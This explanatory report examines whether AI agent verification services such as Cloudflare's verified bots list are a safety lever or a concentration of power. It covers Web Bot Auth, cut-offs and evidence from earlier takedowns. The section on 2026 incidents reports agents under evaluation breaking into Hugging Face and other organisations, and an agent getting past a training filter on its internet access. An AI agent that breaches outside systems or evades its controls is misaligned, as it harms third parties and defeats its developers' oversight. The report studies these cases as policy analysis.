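# Agent verification chokepoints: safety lever or concentration of power

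## What is an agent verification chokepoint, and who controls one today?

An agent verification chokepoint is a service that vets AI agents for so many websites that an agent without its approval cannot use much of the web. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing or buying, with little human direction at each step. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, often on behalf of many users. For example, OpenAI operates ChatGPT agent, and the people who ask it to shop for them are its users. A verification intermediary checks who an agent is and tells websites whether to trust it. Several firms sell this service, and one becomes a chokepoint when enough websites act on its decisions.

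Websites want the help because they have trouble telling automated visitors apart. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the best return fare to New York next month. The agent opens an airline's site in a browser running in a data centre and works through the pages by itself. To the airline, it can look much the same as a program testing stolen credit cards. The airline risks losing a sale if it blocks such visitors and losing money to fraud if it lets them in.

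Cloudflare is the firm closest to controlling a chokepoint. Its network sits in front of its customers' websites, delivering their pages and filtering out attacks. Cloudflare reported in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that more than half of the traffic reaching those sites is automated, with AI agents the fastest-growing part. The figure covers only Cloudflare's customers, not the whole internet, and Cloudflare sells tools for sorting such traffic. Bryan Becker, a product director there, put the share at 51 percent in November 2026 and said he personally believed it would reach 99 percent "pretty quickly", according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

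### One signed request

Operators used to have three ways to identify their bots to websites, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a weakness in each. A bot can send a name in its User-Agent header, the line of a web request that normally gives the type of browser, but anyone can send the same name. An operator can publish the internet addresses its bots use, but cloud companies own most such addresses and rent them out, so an address is only loosely tied to the operator. An operator can also agree on a shared secret with each website, but this becomes impractical beyond a few websites.

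Their replacement is Web Bot Auth, a protocol in which an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards, has taken up the protocol, and the September 2026 text is still a draft.

The operator first generates a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a public key. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not forge one, so the operator publishes it in a small file at a fixed path on its own domain. Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* guide has operators sign that file too, so that nobody can copy it and register it as their own.

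To fetch a page, the agent composes an ordinary HTTP request, the message a browser sends to ask a server for something. Before sending it, the agent signs parts of it with the private key. At a minimum, the signature covers the website's domain (or the page's full address), the address where the operator publishes its keys, a creation time and an expiry time. The agent adds three headers to the request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers and which key made it, and the third gives the address of the key file.

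The draft lets agents sign only the website's domain. Anyone who gets hold of one such request can then reuse its signature on that site until it expires, for any page and any action, so a signature made for reading a product description would also verify on an order. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, and Cloudflare's guide suggests that a minute is often enough. The draft encourages agents to narrow the signature to a single page and a single type of request, but doesn't require it. Even then, the content of a submitted form is unsigned unless the agent adds a separate digest.

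Next the website's server reads the key address from the request, fetches the public key or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it. The website can do this itself. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*, a security vendor's tutorial, shows developers how to run the check with OpenAI's published key and a free code library from Cloudflare. The website can also leave the check to the network in front of it, which fetches each key once and reuses it for many sites. For Cloudflare's customers that network is Cloudflare, which then acts as a verification intermediary even though the protocol doesn't formally require one.

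The last step is deciding whether to admit the agent, refuse it, slow it down or ask for something more. A valid signature shows only that somebody who holds a key published at a certain address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave those questions to "origin policy", where the origin is the website's server. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and set up another. The draft does not try to prevent this, because the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

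Web Bot Auth gives websites limited information about identity. It lets a website know that today's visitor is the same party as yesterday's and, if the key file sits on a well-known domain such as chatgpt.com, that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key. A richer credential could prove cryptographically who runs an agent or what it may do. But Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. An attacker can also insert instructions into an agent's prompt while its credentials remain valid.

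Meunier and Major also don't define a way for websites to share their opinions of an agent with each other. Each site that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar address must therefore judge the agent itself or rely on someone else's judgment. A large bank has the resources to do this itself, but a small shop will mostly rely on a list kept by someone else. Whoever keeps that list has more influence over the agent's access than the protocol does.

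### Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare has published a list of "verified bots" since 2022, at first for bots such as search engine crawlers. In August 2025, Jin-Hee Lee of Cloudflare announced an additional category, signed agents, in *The age of agents*. To qualify, an agent had to take its directions from end users rather than from a single company, run on a platform that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote browsers that Browserbase and Anchor Browser supply to people who build agents. Cloudflare, which competes with some of these firms, added its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, the same day.

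On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into the verified programme. Every entry is now labelled either "Direct", meaning that a single operator sends all the traffic, as with a search crawler, or "Intermediary", meaning that many end users drive the same service. (Cloudflare's "Intermediary" is a kind of agent service, not a verification intermediary.) The second label flags what Cloudflare calls transitive trust, the problem that a website may trust Browserbase but have no reason to trust all of its customers.

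Cloudflare's policy page, *Verified bots*, lists two requirements for admission. First, the agent must identify itself honestly, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of internet addresses with a stable name, or a lookup that ties its address to a domain. Second, it must behave well, which means obeying robots.txt (the file that lists what a website's owner wants crawlers to leave alone), keeping to a reasonable rate of requests, and having no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences. The operator applies through a form, and Cloudflare accepts or rejects the application.

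Cloudflare also removes entries from what it calls its "global allowlist", a list of parties to admit. Some grounds for removal are security risks, such as an attacker taking over the operator's addresses or the operator leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched. The same penalty applies to poor etiquette, such as an AI crawler ignoring a site's request to wait between page loads, and to a mismatch between a service's stated purpose and its traffic.

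The rules can change quickly. In mid-October 2026, Cloudflare's policy treated each service separately, and the company told rejected applicants to ask its support staff for the reason. A month later, it had begun to show reasons in the applicant's dashboard. It had also added a power to revoke verified status for every bot and agent an organisation owns or operates if the organisation repeatedly breaks the rules, or follows them with one agent while breaking them with another. A company like OpenAI, which runs search and training crawlers as well as an agent, could now lose verified status for all of them because of misconduct by one.

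Biometric Update reported that by November 2026 the directory had passed 800 entries and was receiving about 50 applications a week. Many entries are search crawlers, feed readers and uptime monitors rather than AI agents. Cloudflare plans to tighten its requirements by asking operators for evidence that they can hold their own users to account. This is in line with Trusted Agent Delegation, its framework for identifying the people behind agents, which it introduced in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026).

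As a baseline, Cloudflare recommends that most sites allow verified bots and agents. Its default settings long exempted verified bots from the measures that stop other automated visitors, so a site owner who kept the defaults was following Cloudflare's judgement about which bots deserve entry. Customers can now set their own policies for AI crawlers and agents, for a whole site or for single pages.

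Cloudflare is the leading candidate for a chokepoint because it has the list, the checking equipment and the default advice. Whether it already is one depends on how far site owners rely on its judgement to admit or refuse agents, which is hard to measure. The size of the directory shows how many operators want approval, and the volume of automated traffic shows how much there is to sort, but neither gives the share of websites that rely on Cloudflare in this way. Even a count of the websites behind Cloudflare would overstate direct reliance, because some of them set their own rules. Critics at Agent Community already describe the programme as "centralized and curated" in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*.

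### Other gatekeepers

Card networks are building lists of approved shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are meant to let merchants recognise these agents, and both are built on Web Bot Auth, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping*. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes merchants as relying on networks like its own to verify the agents' signatures. A card network may therefore decide which agents to trust but depend on Cloudflare to verify them.

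Security vendors run separate schemes. Fingerprint has its own registration for operators and does not flag registered bots as malicious. Otsuka and colleagues name two more vendors, Vouched, which checks the identity of software much as banks check the identity of customers, and HUMAN Security, which judges an agent by its origin and who delegated the task to it. They find that such products use incompatible credential formats and sources of trust. An operator may therefore have to apply to each vendor separately, but a refusal by one vendor does not bind the others.

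Arkose Labs assumes that agents will not identify themselves. It classifies each session as malicious, as a good agent that identifies itself, or as a good agent that does not, and its customers then allow, monitor or block the session at every step from sign-up to payment. The company claims that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time, a figure that Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) repeats. Arkose sells detection of agents that do not identify themselves, so the figure deserves some suspicion. If it is roughly right, most personal agents have never shown an intermediary a credential.

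Websites can also decide for themselves which agents to admit. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes Cloudflare's proposed open format for registries, which are published lists of agents and their keys. The format would let a site draw on several registries at once. Some large companies instead refuse agents altogether. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, which developed Trusted Agent Delegation with Cloudflare, gave Amazon and JPMorgan Chase as examples. Losing access to Amazon matters a good deal to a shopping agent, and Amazon can refuse agents without an intermediary.

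### Shutdown, a stop inside one organisation, and cut-off

People use "kill switch" for at least three different acts. Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on an AI developer's model, and the agent starts placing fraudulent orders.

The developer could stop serving the model. This shutdown would stop the agent and every other agent that depends on the same model, including those of customers who did nothing wrong. The developer could instead close only the manufacturer's account, which would leave other customers' agents running. Neither measure works if the developer has released the model for download, because the manufacturer can then run a copy on its own machines.

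The manufacturer could stop the agent itself. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch for this purpose. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that a security team can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut its access to the company's network. The tool is part of a platform that monitors agents within an organisation, so it helps a firm control its own agents but not a shop that receives fraudulent orders from someone else's. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easy and the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what it did. The developer and an intermediary would face the same difficulty, since both see less of the manufacturer's business than its own security team does.

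An intermediary such as Cloudflare could cut the agent off by removing it from the verified list, so that websites that follow the list turn it away. The agent would keep running with the manufacturer's files and passwords. It could still send email if it has an account, and visit any website that ignores the list. Unlike the manufacturer's security team, the intermediary can get the agent blocked from other people's websites. It can do this without the operator's cooperation or access to the machine running the agent, which matters most when the operator is the culprit or cannot be found.

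### What an agent loses with its verified status

When an intermediary cuts off an agent, the cut-off takes effect through thousands of separate rules. Cloudflare uses a data field to record whether a visitor is verified, and its customers write rules that read the field. When Cloudflare removes an agent from its verified list, the field no longer marks the agent as verified, and each rule applies whatever its author specified for that case. Site owners don't have to do anything, and some may never notice the change.

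Once Cloudflare stops verifying an agent, a shop that admits verified agents and blocks other bots will block it. Nothing changes at a newspaper that already refuses all agents. On a site that still uses Cloudflare's older defaults, the agent loses its exemption and faces the same obstacles as any other bot, so the site may block it or only give it a puzzle to solve. A company that has written its own rule for the agent and checks the signature itself can keep admitting it, because the operator's public key is on the operator's domain, which Cloudflare does not control. Cloudflare will even turn off its own Web Bot Auth check for customers who want to process signatures themselves. Websites on other networks see no change unless they copy Cloudflare's public directory.

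Losing verified status is therefore weaker than strict revocation, in which a credential's issuer declares it invalid. The agent's signature remains valid, and the agent loses only a recommendation. But where site owners rely on that recommendation to decide which agents to admit, the effect is close to revocation. If the agent is a remote browser with many customers, a site that blocks it turns all of them away, including those who did nothing wrong.

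Agents that sign their requests are also the easiest to refuse, because a signature under Web Bot Auth identifies the visitor as a machine. Lee notes that Cloudflare's own Browser Rendering, which signs its requests, always receives a bot score of 1, the value for traffic that is certainly automated. If a signing agent loses its status, it is still identifiable as a bot and has nothing left to recommend it. An agent that imitates a human visitor has no status to lose and can continue until somebody detects it.

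## What safety benefit does a central cut-off offer?

A central cut-off could improve safety because agents do much of their damage through services that other people run. An agent can only empty a bank account if the bank's systems let it in. Whoever controls that access can limit the damage even if they can't change or stop the agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent infrastructure" for systems outside an agent that shape what it can do, as opposed to changes to the agent itself, such as training its model to refuse harmful requests. The paper compares the two to traffic safety, where driver training improves the driver while traffic lights and speed cameras constrain everyone on the road. The approaches work together, but only the lights and cameras still help when a driver has ignored the training.

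Infrastructure matters most for safety when a model's own safeguards can't be relied on. In the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and note that users can remove their safeguards fairly easily. Websites can still refuse an agent running on such a model when the model's developer can no longer stop it.

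Websites need to tell agents apart to refuse one and admit the rest. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs, which would identify each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. An operating system similarly numbers the programs it is running so that it can stop one and leave the others alone. A Web Bot Auth signature can be traced to the operator's key but need not distinguish one user's instance from another's.

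IDs could also connect events that look unrelated, such as when an agent divides a harmful task among several sub-agents, or harms several companies that each see only their own part. Chan and colleagues point out that existing tools don't solve this, because a login token identifies an agent only to the service that accepts it, and several internet users can share one IP address.

### Delays and coverage

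A cut-off has five steps. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to a particular agent, decide to block that agent, and propagate the decision to websites, which then have to enforce it. The agent carries on during the first four steps, so if it does harm at a steady rate:

harm before the cut = harm rate × (detection delay + attribution delay + decision delay + propagation delay)

The harm that continues after a cut-off depends on enforcement. If the websites that enforce it receive a share *c* of the agent's harmful traffic (the cut-off's coverage), the remaining harm rate is the original rate × (1 − *c*).

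Suppose an agent tries stolen passwords on shopping sites, making 600 attempts an hour. Nobody notices for 2 hours. Tracing the attempts to the agent and deciding to block it takes another hour, and passing the decision to websites takes 1 minute. The agent makes 600 × (2 + 1 + 1/60), or about 1,810, attempts before the block takes effect. If coverage is 60 percent and the agent keeps the same targets, 240 attempts an hour still get through. If it redirects every blocked attempt to a site outside the scheme, the rate returns to 600.

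The figures are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time gives an idea of which steps matter.

| Case | Attempts before the cut | Attempts per hour afterwards | Total in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | – | 600 | 14,400 |
| Example above | 1,810 | 240 | about 6,850 |
| Websites take 12 hours to act on the decision | 9,000 | 240 | about 11,160 |
| Detection takes 1 hour, not 2 | 1,210 | 240 | about 6,490 |
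| Coverage is 80 percent, not 60 | 1,810 | 120 | about 4,330 |

The clearest benefit of a central intermediary is that a cut-off spreads faster and reaches more sites. Without one, somebody has to warn each website, and each website has to judge the warning and write its own rule. Many small shops would never do this. With a shared list, one change reaches every site that relies on it. In the example, spreading the decision in a minute rather than 12 hours prevents about 4,300 attempts on the first day.

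Once the list updates within a minute, updating it faster adds almost no benefit, while wider coverage adds far more. But wider coverage also turns an intermediary into a chokepoint. As more websites act on its decisions, a justified cut-off prevents more harm, but a mistaken one also harms a lawful agent more.

A central intermediary can also detect harm sooner, if the harm is visible in traffic. If the 600 attempts are spread evenly over 300 shops, each shop sees two failed logins an hour, which could easily come from a forgetful customer. An intermediary in front of 180 of those shops sees 360 failed logins an hour from the same agent. The intermediary doesn't have this advantage when a fraudulent order looks normal. The shop may only find out when the cardholder disputes the charge, and the intermediary then depends on the shop to report it.

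Attribution is slow unless the agent signs its requests, and some agents never identify themselves. Even after a correct attribution, the intermediary still has to judge what the agent was doing. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) points out that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", so a website has to know a visitor's intent and behaviour to protect itself. Hundreds of requests a minute to an airline could come from an attacker or a popular fare-comparison service.

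When the evidence is clear, a central cut-off can work without a human decision. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, describes an arrangement between Cloudflare and GitHub, where many programmers store their code. Programmers sometimes accidentally publish API tokens there. These are secret strings that let a program act on someone's account, and anyone who finds one can use it. If GitHub reports a Cloudflare token in a public repository, Cloudflare revokes it automatically. Cloudflare can act this quickly because it can verify that the token is genuine and it runs the service that accepts the token, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of websites to act.

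There is rarely such clear proof of an agent's misconduct, and without it a central intermediary may be slower to block the agent than a single website would be. A shop that blocks an agent on suspicion risks a few sales, but an intermediary that does so could cut off thousands of people from thousands of sites, so it has good reason to wait for more evidence. When an agent attacks only one site, that site will often block it before the intermediary does.

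An intermediary can also approve an agent it should have refused. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without making any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Operators with something to hide may likewise be especially keen to get their agents verified.

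The formula assumes a steady rate of harm, which suits password guessing better than some other threats. Chan and colleagues discuss worms that spread from one AI system to the next through text or images. If the number of infected agents doubles every hour, cutting them off an hour sooner halves the number infected. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents their own channel into a service, so that the service could close it during an outbreak while people keep using the site. An intermediary could help many sites close such channels at once. A faster cut-off helps much less with a single harmful act, such as one large bank transfer, because the harm is done before anyone detects it. The victim then needs a way to undo the transaction.

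### One abuser among many users

A cut-off is precise if it hits only the parties responsible for the harm. This is difficult when several people share an agent. Biometric Update recounts an example from Cloudflare in which Ezra, a personal assistant, runs errands for four clients, and one of them uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The bank sees only Ezra, so it bans her and locks out the other three clients. The ban's precision is one in four. For an agent with 100,000 users, one of whom was responsible, it would be one in 100,000.

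Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes websites that would like to admit agents working for individual users but already block them along with agents engaged in mass abuse, because they cannot tell the two apart. Low precision also lengthens the decision delay, since an intermediary will hesitate to remove an agent if most of the people affected are innocent.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity designed their Trusted Agent Delegation framework to fix this. It is based on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which says that a website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as if the user had visited directly (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The agent and its operator should be accountable too, because an agent can work around the clock and do many things in parallel.

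The framework has four tiers of user identification, and a website would choose among them according to the risk.

| Tier | What the website receives | What it can block | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier for the user | Only the agent as a whole | No added cost |
| Session | An identifier for one agent instance during one session | That session | Small, if the identifier expires with the session |
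| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | The user's requests across sessions | The website can build up a history of the user |
| Unique | A third-party identifier that is the same everywhere, such as a government ID | The person, even under a new account | Websites can link the person's activity across the web |

A newspaper might require no credential when an agent reads a free article, while a bank might require the unique tier before an agent can open an account. World ID, a Tools for Humanity credential meant to prove that its holder is human, would also qualify for the unique tier, so the company stands to gain if websites demand the strictest level of identification.

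Cloudflare has already built a tool for blocking one user. Its Account Abuse Protection service, which was in early access in November 2026, flags logins and sign-ups that come from personal agents and gives the website a hashed user ID. A hash is a code calculated from some input. The same input always produces the same code, but the code does not directly reveal the input. The website can write a firewall rule that blocks one hashed ID without blocking the agent's other users. The bank in the example could ban one client and keep serving the other three.

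In this case the website cuts off access using the intermediary's equipment, and the agent keeps its verified status everywhere. The framework would also involve the operator. A website would report abusive users to the operator, which would have to act against them, much as email providers act on spam reports. An operator can close a user's account, which stops that person from using its agent on any website, including websites that don't use Cloudflare. This only works with operators willing to discipline their paying customers. Cloudflare has given no date for requiring evidence of such controls. Rijo also notes that the coalition behind the framework had not named its members.

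More precise blocking requires more information about users. A hashed ID still lets a website recognise a returning user without knowing their name. Someone with a list of possible user IDs may also be able to work out whose it is by hashing each one and looking for a match, unless the hash includes a secret. With a unique identifier, someone blocked by mistake could not get back in by opening a new account or switching to another agent.

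Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep users' identities from websites and disclose them only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary would then hold sensitive data that thieves could target. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could put people in danger, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to voice new ideas. If the logs tied to agent IDs leaked, attackers could use them to pick out valuable targets.

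Mozilla's *The web should remain anonymous by default* compares ordinary browsing to walking into a shop without introducing yourself, and warns that routine identification could lead to a "papers, please" web in which sites no longer accept that anonymity. Anonymous credentials, which prove something about a visitor without revealing who the visitor is, might reduce the loss of privacy.

### Who stopped the agents of 2026?

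In several incidents in 2026, agents got into outside systems while their developers were testing or training them. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had established that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then the break-in had been over for days. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access.

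The developers responded mainly by containing these agents or halting their own tests and training. In the formula, that counts as 100 percent coverage, more than a cut-off is likely to reach.

Taking the agents off a verified list would probably have done little. A developer that believes its test agents are sealed off from the internet has no reason to register them, and an agent that breaks into a system does not rely on the owner's permission. A security firm filtering the victim's traffic might have blocked the attack, but it would not have needed a registry to do so.

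An intermediary might have helped more with attribution. If the requests in the July attack had included an ID that led back to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company during the attack. But developers would have to attach IDs to all their agents' traffic, including traffic from agents that aren't supposed to reach the internet, and an agent that evades one control might evade this one too.

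Other disputes in 2026 were about personal agents that people had chosen to use. Maynard's *Des agents silencieux sont déjà présents sur votre site* reports that Amazon shut Meta's agent Muse out of its store on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to be storing customers' login details. JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customer accounts on October 13, and Citi, Schwab and Bank of America took similar steps that week. Maynard works for Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare that also sells bot-management tools.

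The banks blocked outside agents as a class, including those following a customer's instructions. A central intermediary would offer more to a small shop, which is unlikely to notice an abusive agent before losing money.

The intermediary would help most if a criminal were running a downloaded model against many small websites, since there would be no cooperative developer to call. Bengio and colleagues call for research on monitoring groups of agents so that somebody can detect and shut down coordinated misuse. The July and September incidents don't show how well an intermediary would do this, because OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing.

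## Does cutting off abusers at a chokepoint work in practice?

Verified lists for AI agents are little more than a year old, so the best evidence on cut-offs comes from earlier campaigns against online crime. In several of these campaigns, researchers measured abuse before and after the cut-off. One campaign nearly ended an illegal trade, while others reduced attacks for about six weeks.

### Three banks behind most spam

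In 2010, someone selling counterfeit Viagra through spam email needed a domain name, a server to host the shop and a bank to accept card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software by the business behind them. They then placed orders, and for 76 purchases they could see which bank had collected the money for the seller.

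There were only 13 such banks. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each product. The 95 percent figure is based on the assumption that all the shops run by one business used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two small exceptions.

| What the seller needed | Share of the largest supplier | Alternatives | Cost of a replacement |
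|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40 percent | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web server | Just over 10 percent | Thousands of hosting firms and millions of hijacked computers | $5 to $200 per 1,000 hijacked computers |
| Bank account for card payments | Over 60 percent | A few banks willing to take such sellers | Days or weeks, plus any money the old bank withheld |

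Domain registration was concentrated too, but a seller who lost a domain could buy another within minutes. By contrast, Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open a new bank account in less than five days. They kept ordering from the main sellers for four months after the study and saw only one new bank. They did not close any accounts, so they identified where a cut-off should hurt sellers but did not test it.

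### What happened when the accounts closed

Brand owners soon tried to cut off counterfeiters by complaining to the card networks. They would buy a counterfeit to find out which account received the money, then report the account to the network, which told the account's bank to act or face fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) found in *Priceless* that all but a handful of the reported accounts disappeared within 30 days.

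Researchers followed 40 businesses, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software, for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, and 429 went through. Whenever an account dropped out of use, they looked at what happened to their next order from the same business.

| Next order from the same business | Accounts with no known complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
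| Went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| No further order succeeded | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

After a complaint, sellers were much more likely to change banks, but only slightly more likely to stop selling. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks held back part of a risky seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines, and a seller who had to leave could lose more than $1 million.

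Software sellers fared worse than medicine sellers. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 complaints about software accounts, compared with 4 of the 32 about medicine accounts. The numbers are small, and a failed order doesn't always mean that the seller had lost its bank, because some sellers had begun refusing customers they suspected were investigators.

Messages between the sellers suggest a larger effect. In late November 2011, the software seller OEMPay told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close until it found another. Soon afterwards, someone wrote on a Russian-language forum, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed." McCoy and colleagues did not measure total sales, and their data end in mid-2012, so they can't show whether the trade later recovered.

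They credit the campaign's persistence. One large software company complained about every business selling counterfeit software and pursued each new account as it opened. Even a payment firm that specialised in risky clients had little reason to accept a seller whose account would soon be closed. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and that market was larger and more profitable.

The sellers also adapted. Two software businesses kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Another took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Medicine sellers disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. In 2010, close to 90 percent of their transactions carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a false one. Some sellers tried Western Union, PayPal or Bitcoin, but the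 software sellers, at least, had little success.

### Takedowns that wore off

Cutting off abusers has had less lasting effect where they could easily replace the service they lost. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that can send spam. Email security firms estimated at the time that spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. The spammers found other hosts for their control servers, and volumes recovered within months.

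The best measurements come from police action against DDoS-for-hire services, also called booters. Customers pay as little as a few dollars a month to flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, taking about half of the market offline. Cloudflare and the domain registrar Namecheap were among the companies that helped.

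Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, compared attacks before and after the seizures in four datasets. Two came from decoy servers that attackers mistake for machines they can exploit. Recorded attacks fell from about 45,000 a week to 25,000 in one and from about 80,000 to 40,000 in the other. The booters' own published totals fell proportionally less, from about 55 million a week to 45 million. In the fourth dataset, from the security company Netscout, the type of attack that booters use most often fell by about 30 percent. Vu and colleagues put the overall fall at 20 to 40 percent, and it lasted at most about six weeks. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the seizures may explain only part of the fall.

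Of the 48 booters, 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Many customers must therefore have found another service or method. Two large booters, responsible for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived the whole campaign. Vu and colleagues attribute much of the recovery to new, smaller booters.

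Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023. All 11 booters behind them returned, typically within two days, and attack numbers did not clearly fall. A typical operator took 2 hours to get a site working on a newly registered domain, down from 8 hours after the first seizures. Operators also relied less on American companies, whose share of the seized domains' registrations fell from 88 percent to 69 percent.

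An earlier round of seizures in 2018 had a similar result. One booter had registered a spare domain in advance, and within three days of the seizure its new site was among the million most popular on the web, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). The misconfigured servers that amplify the attacks also stayed online after the seizures.

In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a DDoS-for-hire service that had already lost a domain in 2022 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Markovic (2026) reports in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* that it was used in hundreds of thousands of attacks, but Greig, citing court documents, reports hundreds.

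Payment cut-offs also hurt booters. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cut-offs could limit these services and make it riskier for them to accept payments. When PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, their revenue fell significantly and they switched to cryptocurrency. Their customers were evidently more willing to pay in cryptocurrency than people buying counterfeit software were.

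Police have increasingly targeted the customers of booters. In April 2026, they sent more than 75,000 warnings to suspected users and took down 53 domains, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The article doesn't give the operation's effect on attacks, but there is some evidence that warnings help. Vu and colleagues describe a British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling people that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

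### How hard is an agent's approval to replace?

The payment campaign hurt software sellers because they needed card payments to make sales, few banks would take them, and a new account was slow and costly to get. Booters, by contrast, could get a new domain in hours and tell their customers about it on Telegram. An agent verification chokepoint could resemble either case, depending on who runs the agent.

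A well-known shopping agent is more like the software sellers. It has to get into shops to be useful, and its operator can't abandon its name without losing its customers. If the intermediary can revoke approval for everything the company runs, as Cloudflare now can, the company can't regain access by replacing the agent's credential, so it has a strong incentive to fix the problem.

Someone using an agent to guess passwords is more like a booter. They can start again with a new key on a cheap new domain, and they may not need the intermediary's approval if their agent can imitate a human visitor or move to websites that don't check.

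An intermediary could make approval harder to replace by requiring new operators to wait, prove their identity or leave a deposit, much as banks did with risky sellers. Google (2015) reported that its work against bulk account registration raised the black-market price of accounts by 30 to 40 percent. A similar rise might discourage an abuser with thin margins, but it would matter little to one expecting a large profit. Deposits and delays would also burden small, honest developers, possibly more than they would a well-funded criminal.

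Payments could be a better place to cut off agents that buy things. An agent that pays through Visa's or Mastercard's scheme for agents needs that network's approval, and a rejected operator has few other networks to turn to. But a thief's agent can bypass the scheme by typing a stolen card number into an ordinary checkout page, where the shop and the bank have to catch it with their existing fraud checks.

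### The agents that never sign

The main objection to a central cut-off is that it catches operators who follow the rules and misses the dangerous ones. A criminal has no reason to register an agent if registration only makes it easier to block.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides agent systems into three tiers. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent, so it can require all of them to carry credentials. In the second, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, as in a marketplace that can expel a member. In the third, agents operate on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. With each successive tier, controls move further beyond the reach of the organisation deploying an agent.

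Agents visiting public websites are mostly in the last tier, where nobody can make every operator adopt a credential. Control is weakest over agents that people run on their own computers with downloaded models. OpenAI can close the account of someone who misuses ChatGPT agent, but a self-hosted agent may have no company that could vouch for its user or withdraw a credential.

If Arkose Labs is right that personal agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time, and harmful agents do so no more often, then cutting off every identified agent would stop less than 3 percent of harmful agent traffic. The share could be even lower, since abusers have more reason to hide. This is only a rough guide, because Arkose's figure covers personal agents rather than harmful ones.

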